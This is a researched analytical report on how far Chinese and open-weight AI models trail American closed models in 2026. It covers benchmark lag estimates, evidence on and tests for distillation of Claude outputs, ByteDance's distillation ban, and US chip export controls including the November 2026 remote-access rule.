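The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 had beaten Fable 5 and Sol at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps) and had placed above Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking. The headline went well beyond this evidence. Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 as its flagship in June, so the text ranking put K3 ahead of a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

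Moonshot's own results didn't support the headline either. It published scores on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these counts probably overstate K3's ability. K3 came second, behind only Fable 5, on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office projects. That result is better evidence of its ability, because Moonshot could hardly have trained on the test's tasks.

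K3's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. Moonshot also raised the price of a million output tokens from $4 to $15. An average task in the index cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol, so K3 had lost most of the price advantage that people associate with Chinese models.

Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, suggested that Kimi K3 had cut the gap with American models from six to nine months, a debated figure, to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and noted that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Thezvi also wrote that "the months are denser now". If American models now improve faster, a five-month gap is a larger difference in capability than it used to be.

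K3's high rankings didn't last. By September it had slipped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index. On an index by the testing firm Vals AI, it ranked second at release, but by early September it was tenth on the index's second version, which the newer Claude Opus 5 led. In the meantime, American companies had released better models and both testing firms had changed their tests.

### Mozilla's estimates

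Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published two estimates of the gap between open and closed models that summer. Its July report put closed models 3.3 percentage points ahead on average across leading benchmarks. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the lead had been 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025. The July report also found the gap narrowing faster than expected, although its own figures show it widening after R1's release.

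The September edition gave a gap of 4.4 months, using data from the research nonprofit METR. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that this length was 8 to 12 hours for closed models. Mozilla calculates that it doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

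If closed models were at the open models' present level 4.4 months ago, they can now handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. At Mozilla's growth rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This estimate is tentative because it relies on two fitted lines, and small changes in either growth rate would shift the date considerably.

Tom's Hardware notes that 4.4 months is in line with Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. That agreement depends on Epoch AI's 5% rule, without which its figure would be six months. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

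The 4.4-month estimate also holds only if somebody else runs the model. K3's files are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server was 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 below. A small company that downloads a model to keep its data private is therefore much further behind the frontier than these estimates suggest.

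### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the growing lag

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to publish the weights on November 4. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described it as a further-trained version of K3, with especially large gains in tasks that involve repeated coding, debugging and revision. It overtook the other open-weight models and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. That month, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions to keep them out of training data.

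Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he takes the date a developer published a model's weights, looks back for the closed model that had already matched or beaten its score, and counts the days between the two. The scores come from a fixed version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses item response theory, because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index keep changing.

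When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. On December 3, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. On a chart, this lag rises by one day every day, then drops when a developer releases a better open-weight model.

Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives its smallest value. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on July 27, when K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's count. K3.1 Pro's weights came 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag averaged about 145 days over that period, growing to 195 days before falling to 64.

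Moonshot's earlier models followed the same pattern on Epoch AI's scale. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 when it came out in January 2026, 5.7 months after GPT-5, the first American model to score above that level. Moonshot's lag had grown to 8.4 months by April, when K2.6 replaced K2.5 and reduced the lag to five months.

A lag measured in days also doesn't show how far ahead the leader has moved. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. Fable 5.2 added no days to K3.1 Pro's lag, because Raschka was already counting from Fable 5.1.

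Tom's Hardware's figures from late November put K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The two articles may have used different versions of the index or different American models. Both gaps are well above April's six points, but Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index after April, so the increase doesn't measure how much the gap grew.

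CAISI doesn't appear to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. Its most recent work on a Kimi model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking.

### The estimates side by side

| Date | Source | Gap | Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | US-China | Best model from each country, day by day | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
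| September 2025 | NIST | US-China | DeepSeek V3.1 and the best of four American models | CAISI's benchmarks | Over 20% more software and cyber tasks solved by the American model |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-closed | Best open-weight model and best model overall | ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| December 2025 | NIST | US-China | Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 and Opus 4 | Eight benchmarks | Behind in agentic tasks, ahead on one mathematics test |
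| Spring 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | US-China | Best model from each country | Users' preferences | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Open-closed | Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 | Intelligence Index | 6 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | US-China | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models | Nine benchmarks, IRT | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-closed | Best open-weight and best closed model, day by day | ECI | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule), 8 points |
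| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Open-closed | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | US-China | Kimi K3 and its nearest American neighbours | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Mozilla, in Business Standard | Open-closed | Frontier open-weight and closed models | Average of benchmarks | 3.3 percentage points |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-closed | Trends for open-weight and closed models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
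| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | US-China | Leading models | LiveBench | 3% |
| December 3, 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-closed | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 93 days |

### Which gaps are shrinking

The US-China gap on Epoch AI's scale shrank considerably between May 2024 and early 2025, then grew until the end of 2025. It has probably narrowed since. Moonshot's lag was 5.7 months for K2.5, 5.0 for K2.6 and about 4.4 for K3. These lags are comparable because each was measured at the model's release, but the uncertainty in K3's score alone is larger than the improvement from K2.5 to K3.

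CAISI's results point weakly in the same direction. The lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, but the set of benchmarks had also changed. The 2.7% and 3% figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

The measures disagree more about the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. In ECI points, the gap rose from about 7 to 8, but the 90% interval for the second figure is 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. The gap has narrowed on yaroslavvb's chart since late 2024 and widened across the benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*. Raschka's release-day figures fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but not every open model fits this trend. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024,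 and Amazon's more recent Ergo was 175.

The mix of tests explains much of this disagreement. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post from June 2026, calculated how far open models lagged closed ones on each of 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most of the others. An index weighted towards programming will therefore show open models catching up, while one that emphasises other skills may show them falling behind. The post's title predicted a frontier open-source model for December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open-source model 93 days behind.

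The recent narrowing also depends heavily on one company. In November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 46 points on the Intelligence Index. The next-best open-weight models were Tencent's Hy4 with 35, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 33 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 32. Without Moonshot, the best Chinese open-weight model would have been only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, from the American startup Thinking Machines.

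## How much of the catching-up comes from copying

Chinese developers have very likely trained on large amounts of text from American models, but nobody outside those companies knows how much this has improved their models. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, which could fit either view.

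Several American observers give copying less weight. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation alone couldn't explain the model's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. OpenAI has accused Chinese labs of distillation since 2025, so Ball had no obvious reason to play it down. thezvi thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story". Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, the stages after a base model is finished.

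Nearly everyone agrees that distillation helps, but they disagree about how far behind Chinese models would be without it. This is hard to estimate because their developers were also building larger models, getting more chips and inventing their own methods.

### What the number of exchanges can show

Anthropic counts exchanges with Claude, not tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text needs assumptions. If each reply was 3,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $25, the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would come to about 86 billion tokens and cost about $2.2 million. That much text is under 1% of what is used to train a base model, assuming 15 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3.

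For post-training, 86 billion tokens is a lot. It is about 20 times the collection DeepSeek used to distill R1, and over four times the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used to train Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build.

The length of the replies is the least certain assumption. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and the table applies both figures to Anthropic's totals.

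| Company and disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens at 3,000 each | Cost at $25 per million | Share of 15 trillion | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.45 billion | $11,000 | 0.003% | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February | 16.4 million | 49 billion | $1.2 million | 0.3% | 164 to 410 billion |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 86 billion | $2.2 million | 0.6% | 288 to 720 billion |
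| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 453 billion | $11.3 million | 3% | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

DeepSeek's February total is small on either assumption. Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on V4, and guessed that a small team had collected the data without most of the company knowing. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek took place in July, three months after V4's release, so they can't have contributed to it. DeepSeek may have used other American models much more.

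A tiny total can make a large effect unlikely, but labs didn't use all of these exchanges for training, so even a huge total doesn't establish that there was an effect. Lambert adds that training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't understand well.

The volume of copying alone doesn't explain which Chinese lab is ahead. Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges between May and July to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot has built the strongest Chinese models since then. Either Moonshot made much better use of its exchanges, or other factors mattered more than copying.

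### From copied text to a better model

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the benefit of copying in terms of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An algorithm that both sides can use doesn't shrink the Chinese companies' disadvantage, but distillation can, because it mostly helps the side with the weaker models.

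Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. For example, if copying tripled the effective computing power of a lab that had 10% of its rival's, the lab would perform as though it had 30%.

Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this guess is thin. Qwen models distilled from R1 matched other models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with several times less pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test with at least a hundred times less. But these were small models learning a narrow set of skills. Olmo 3, a broader example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

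Lambert argues that the benefit of copying is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that labs mainly use copied text near the start of post-training, when the model learns from around a million worked examples. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and accounts for a growing share of final performance. It requires the model to produce its own attempts, so a lab can't replace them with Claude's.

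Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a Chinese lab can have the best American models grade its own model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap* that a large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and that grading them all with a model like Claude Fable 5 would be far too slow and expensive.

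The cost argument looks weaker now than it did in July, because a lab could afford to have Claude grade at least some of its training. Anthropic has since attributed 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba, several times the number of attempts in such a run, and resellers often charge much less than the official price. Speed may still be a problem, and most of the requests Anthropic describes were for reasoning rather than grades.

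Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone can download GLM-5.2 or K3 and collect as many complete reasoning traces as they like, with no fake accounts. If distillation were enough to match a model, every competent lab could have matched these two, and that hasn't happened. This is a good argument that copying isn't sufficient, but copying could still matter to a lab that already has a strong base model and good reinforcement learning.

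The closest they come to a number is "a few months on a specific domain". They mean subjects where American labs are well ahead, such as research-level physics, and a first batch of answers helps a follower get started. A few months would be a large share of K3's lag of about five months, but the estimate applies only to individual subjects. In programming and mathematics, Lambert thinks Chinese labs mostly do the same work as American ones, writing hard problems and training on them.

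### Inventions, size and the advantage of following

Some Chinese advances can't have come from copied text. One is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024. When a language model writes a token, it refers back to all the earlier ones, and to save time it stores two lists of numbers for each of them in every layer. In long conversations these lists fill the chips' memory. DeepSeek's method stores one short compressed list instead and computes the two full lists from it. In DeepSeek's V3 model this takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention of the same dimensions would need 32,768.

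Moonshot's Kimi delta attention, from October 2025, replaces the growing store with a fixed-size summary. For each new token, the model compares what the summary holds with what it should hold and writes in only the difference, while older information fades at learned rates. Moonshot used this in three out of every four layers, which cuts the memory needed for long texts by about three quarters.

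Distillation doesn't explain these inventions, because nobody can learn a model's internal design by reading its answers. The inventions make models cheaper to train and run, and AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, considers Chinese labs the world leaders in this kind of research. But DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so American labs can use them too. Epoch AI says the biggest ideas, including reasoning models, came from companies with far more computing power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles.

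K3's 2.8 trillion weights probably explain more of its improvement than copying does, and thezvi wasn't sure it was any better than one would expect from a Kimi model that large. According to scaling01, the head of the coding company Cursor said that Claude Opus and GPT models were about as large as Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion weights. If that's right, K3 needed nearly twice the size to compete with them, though American labs don't publish these figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a further-trained version of K3, so its gains came from post-training, where copied text is most useful, rather than from size.

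Following is also easier than leading. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a system nearly as good within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. It scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and a lag of that length doesn't by itself require copied outputs.

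Epoch AI doubts that following a known direction can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, because a lab still has to run many experiments and then train the model. A Moonshot engineer was more optimistic, telling Lambert that it helps not to be pushing the frontier. Lambert and Brand list other advantages unrelated to copying the outputs of American models. Chinese labs have small teams working on a single model, serve relatively few customers and so can spend more of their computing power on training, and have begun to buy training data from specialist companies.

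### Faster progress since late 2025

scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for a change in the speed of Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power, data and talent.

These dates fit distillation poorly. The US security agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, almost a year before the acceleration, and Anthropic's largest totals come from the summer of 2026, well after it. The acceleration also doesn't appear on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, so it probably comes largely from the programming and agent tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index. The accused labs tried hardest to get those skills from Claude, but labs also often use reinforcement learning to improve them. scaling01 may have exaggerated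 the change by looking at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, and doesn't think highly of the method either.

scaling01 also proposed a more direct test. American models refuse many questions about hacking and dangerous biology, so distillers should find it harder to collect good answers. A model that owes a lot to copying should therefore be weaker in these subjects than in others.

GLM-5.2 seemed to fit this prediction. It matched only Claude Opus 4.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, although its published coding scores were close to those of the much newer Opus 4.8. But CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber capabilities than overall, which counts against the prediction. Weak hacking skills could also come from a developer's focus on popular benchmarks, which mostly test other skills.

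US agencies claim that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and thezvi suspected the same, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert concluded that Fable probably had no effect. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a lab can start collecting a model's answers within a day, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, but it could hardly have built K3's basic abilities on them.

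### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, forbids its own researchers to distill competitors' models. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the Chinese outlet Guixinren, which relied on anonymous insiders. In 2023, after some engineers used text from OpenAI's API in research on a small model, ByteDance barred such text from its training data. It later compared samples of its models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch data workers who secretly used GPT.

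Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, have at least three times reopened the question of whether to train on American models' answers. They first asked to do so after DeepSeek released R1, and asked again around the end of 2025, as their American rivals began to use much better Nvidia chips. The third debate followed the release of K3 by a company far smaller than ByteDance. This time the researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models as a compromise, since that requires no false accounts.

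ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected the compromise. The company then explicitly banned distilling outside open-weight models, including K3, but it still lets Seed distill its own. TechNode (2026) cautions that the report it drew on described a statement at a Seed meeting, not a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

Accounts of Zhang's motives differ. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted, among other things, to avoid more trouble in Washington over TikTok, but Guixinren's sources said TikTok was barely a factor. Reuters, citing The Paper, reported that Zhang told staff to avoid distillation and said AI development requires "long-termism and delayed gratification". The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him (in AI Under Heaven's translation) as saying that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" Claude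 that way.

A student model isn't always worse than its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A Chinese model could likewise outperform the Claude model it learned from, especially with additional reinforcement learning. It would have more trouble outperforming the newer Claude that Anthropic had built in the meantime.

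ByteDance is also the closest we have to a comparison group. Guixinren says ByteDance's Seed had more money and a larger talent pool than Moonshot but no language model as well regarded, as we would expect if copying helped a lot. But one company is weak evidence. ByteDance may have had different priorities, since it did very well in video generation, and its researchers were only guessing how much their rivals had gained from distillation.

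### Testing models for their teachers

A student model can pick up its teacher's writing habits along with its skills. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked other models to name the author of each. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6.

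Part of this change can be explained without copying. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, before K3 came out, and a model that doesn't recognise an author tends to guess a famous one. Desai and colleagues therefore checked the reasons the three models gave. For most open-weight texts attributed to Claude, the models cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, sharing traits such as Claude's dry wit. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is good evidence that Claude's text influenced both models, directly or indirectly.

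The three models attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max to GPT, although Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers. Qwen may have learned programming and reasoning from Claude without picking up Claude's way of writing stories. If so, a test of literary style can miss much of the copying that matters.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use probabilities instead. They take a suspected student, S, and an earlier model from the same family, R, and measure how well each predicts a text y that a possible teacher wrote:

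score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

Here ℓ is the average of −log p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, so a lower ℓ means a better prediction. Suppose ℓ falls from 0.95 in R to 0.70 in S on Claude's text, and from 0.65 to 0.60 on GPT's. S still predicts GPT's text better, but the test would identify Claude as the teacher because ℓ fell by 0.25 on Claude's text and only 0.05 on GPT's.

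The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, and for seven public models distilled from R1. It was less reliable at deciding whether a model had any of the suspected teachers, and was right only about 60% of the time when the researchers hadn't calibrated it on a particular teacher. When they gave it R1's final answers without the reasoning traces, it didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. This is a serious limitation because American labs hide their models' traces.

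Rawat and colleagues also tried the test on models with unknown teachers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched R1 best, so one Chinese lab may have learned from another. R1's closest matches included OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ. DeepSeek said in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper that OpenAI's answers had entered its training data unintentionally, through web pages. The test result is consistent with that account, because text from the web and text from a covert campaign could leave similar traces. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

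Other tests have similar gaps. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also identified every known teacher it tried, but its main benchmark covers only five model families, none of them Chinese. A test limited to those five will point to a Western teacher even if the real one was Chinese. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) trains some models on a teacher's reasoning and others without it, then checks which group a suspect model resembles. This worked in a small trial with one teacher.

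An American lab could also watermark its model's outputs, giving them a slight, hidden bias in word choice, so that it could later look for signs of copying. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models trained on watermarked text inherited the bias strongly enough for a statistical test to detect it. This would help distinguish the lab's own outputs from ordinary web text, but watermarked answers can also end up online.

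None of these tests measures how much a student model gained from its teacher. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues could identify a small model's teacher after only 32 training examples. K3's resemblance to Claude could therefore come from a large and valuable collection of Claude outputs, or from a modest one that mostly changed K3's tone.

### What would separate the causes

The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with the copied text and once without. A Chinese lab could do this, but Brand doubts that any will publish the result, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the text. Full disclosure of training data would also help, but labs that publish their weights rarely publish their data. Outsiders therefore have to rely on statements they can't check, like DeepSeek's.

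The remaining option is to watch what happens if American companies manage to cut off access. The blog Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs like Moonshot, because larger companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. If copying is the main cause of the catching-up, the accused labs should slow down sharply on new kinds of tasks, while ByteDance should hardly be affected. If copying is a minor cause, the accused labs and ByteDance should all continue much as before.

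Even this comparison would take time, since labs could keep using text they had already collected, buy other people's conversations or distill open-weight models. Washington is also tightening China's access to advanced chips, as Reuters reported in November. If Chinese progress slows while both restrictions are in force, it will be hard to tell which one caused the slowdown.

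## Chips, computing power and copied outputs

The US government began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022, more than two years before the dispute over DeepSeek-R1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones, so officials expected the controls to slow Chinese developers.

### From banned chips to rented ones

The 2022 rules limited how fast a chip could process data and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed the H800, which stayed just within the limits and did nearly the same work as the banned chips. The government took about a year to ban it too, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime, according to Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?*. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model behind R1.

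In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density to stop buyers getting around the rules with many smaller chips. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In December 2024, it extended the controls to some kinds of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

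In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put the first controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That spring it also blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, but allowed them again in July, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported.

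In December 2025 the US government went further and began to approve sales of much more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), suppliers had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China by May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868. But the records list the orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping these products to China.

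Chinese companies found they could rent the chips they couldn't buy. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether that included selling the entity computing time in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and new data centres there supplied computing power to China.

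### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and operators that already had such customers must get one by February 17, 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for social media users. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

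Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. DeepSeek priced V3's $5.6 million training run at $2 per chip-hour, which works out to about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 chips of similar speed, the run would take about five months. A model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, with four times as many weights, would probably take much longer.

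The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would work for answering customers' questions, but pretraining a large model that way would be much harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates.

The rule also seems inconsistent with the licences BIS had just been granting. BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, about 100 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

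Two other weaknesses may matter more. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rented computing from Malaysia to the Washington suburbs. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, but it had previously advised that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had lobbied for a law to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one.

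### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

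These shares are based on where the chips are located, so they leave out most of what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If Epoch AI's 10% represents the other three-fifths, Chinese companies can use about 17% of the world's total, and the American lead shrinks from roughly 7:1 to 4:1.

Smuggling makes the true figure even harder to know. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Trade records offer some support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

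Some estimates of the American lead are much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts it at 16 to one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same ratio to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but describes it as an advantage in training compute. That would differ from the ratio of total chips in each country, since many chips are used to serve customers.

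National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips one developer can use at once. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026).

### Copying as a substitute for chips

Suppose a Chinese lab wants correct worked solutions to a set of hard problems. Its own model solves each problem once in 50 attempts, and Claude solves it once in two. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the lab would have to generate about 500,000 tokens on its own chips for each correct solution. Or it could buy 20,000 tokens from Claude for 50 cents, at $25 per million, and Anthropic's chips would generate them.

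In this example, copied answers substitute for chips and are most useful to a lab that has few. The former Alibaba engineer who spoke to Reuters made essentially this argument. The Straits Times concludes that China's growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls.

By Heffernan's account, the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs recover roughly half of it. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, a little over three months, then distillation helps Chinese labs as much as two doublings would, or four times as much computing power. That is close to Epoch AI's guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap "severalfold".

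But it may overstate the effect of distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives nearly the same figures. It estimates that China lags by six to seven months, and would lag by 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow the United States closely. It attributes the difference to "drafting", which includes distillation but also published research, stolen secrets and training materials that American labs have already shown to be useful. If that's right, the fourfold figure is an upper limit on the effect of distillation.

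### Copying as a reason to need chips

Anthropic accepts that distillation undermines the controls, but it argues that copying and chips each make the other more useful. It wrote in February that extracting a model's capabilities at scale "requires access to advanced chips", so restricting chips also limits copying.

This argument is weak if taken literally. The American company's chips generate the answers, and training on those answers takes comparatively little computing power. If the exchanges described in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged 3,000 tokens, a lab could train on all of them several times with a few percent of the computing power needed for pretraining.

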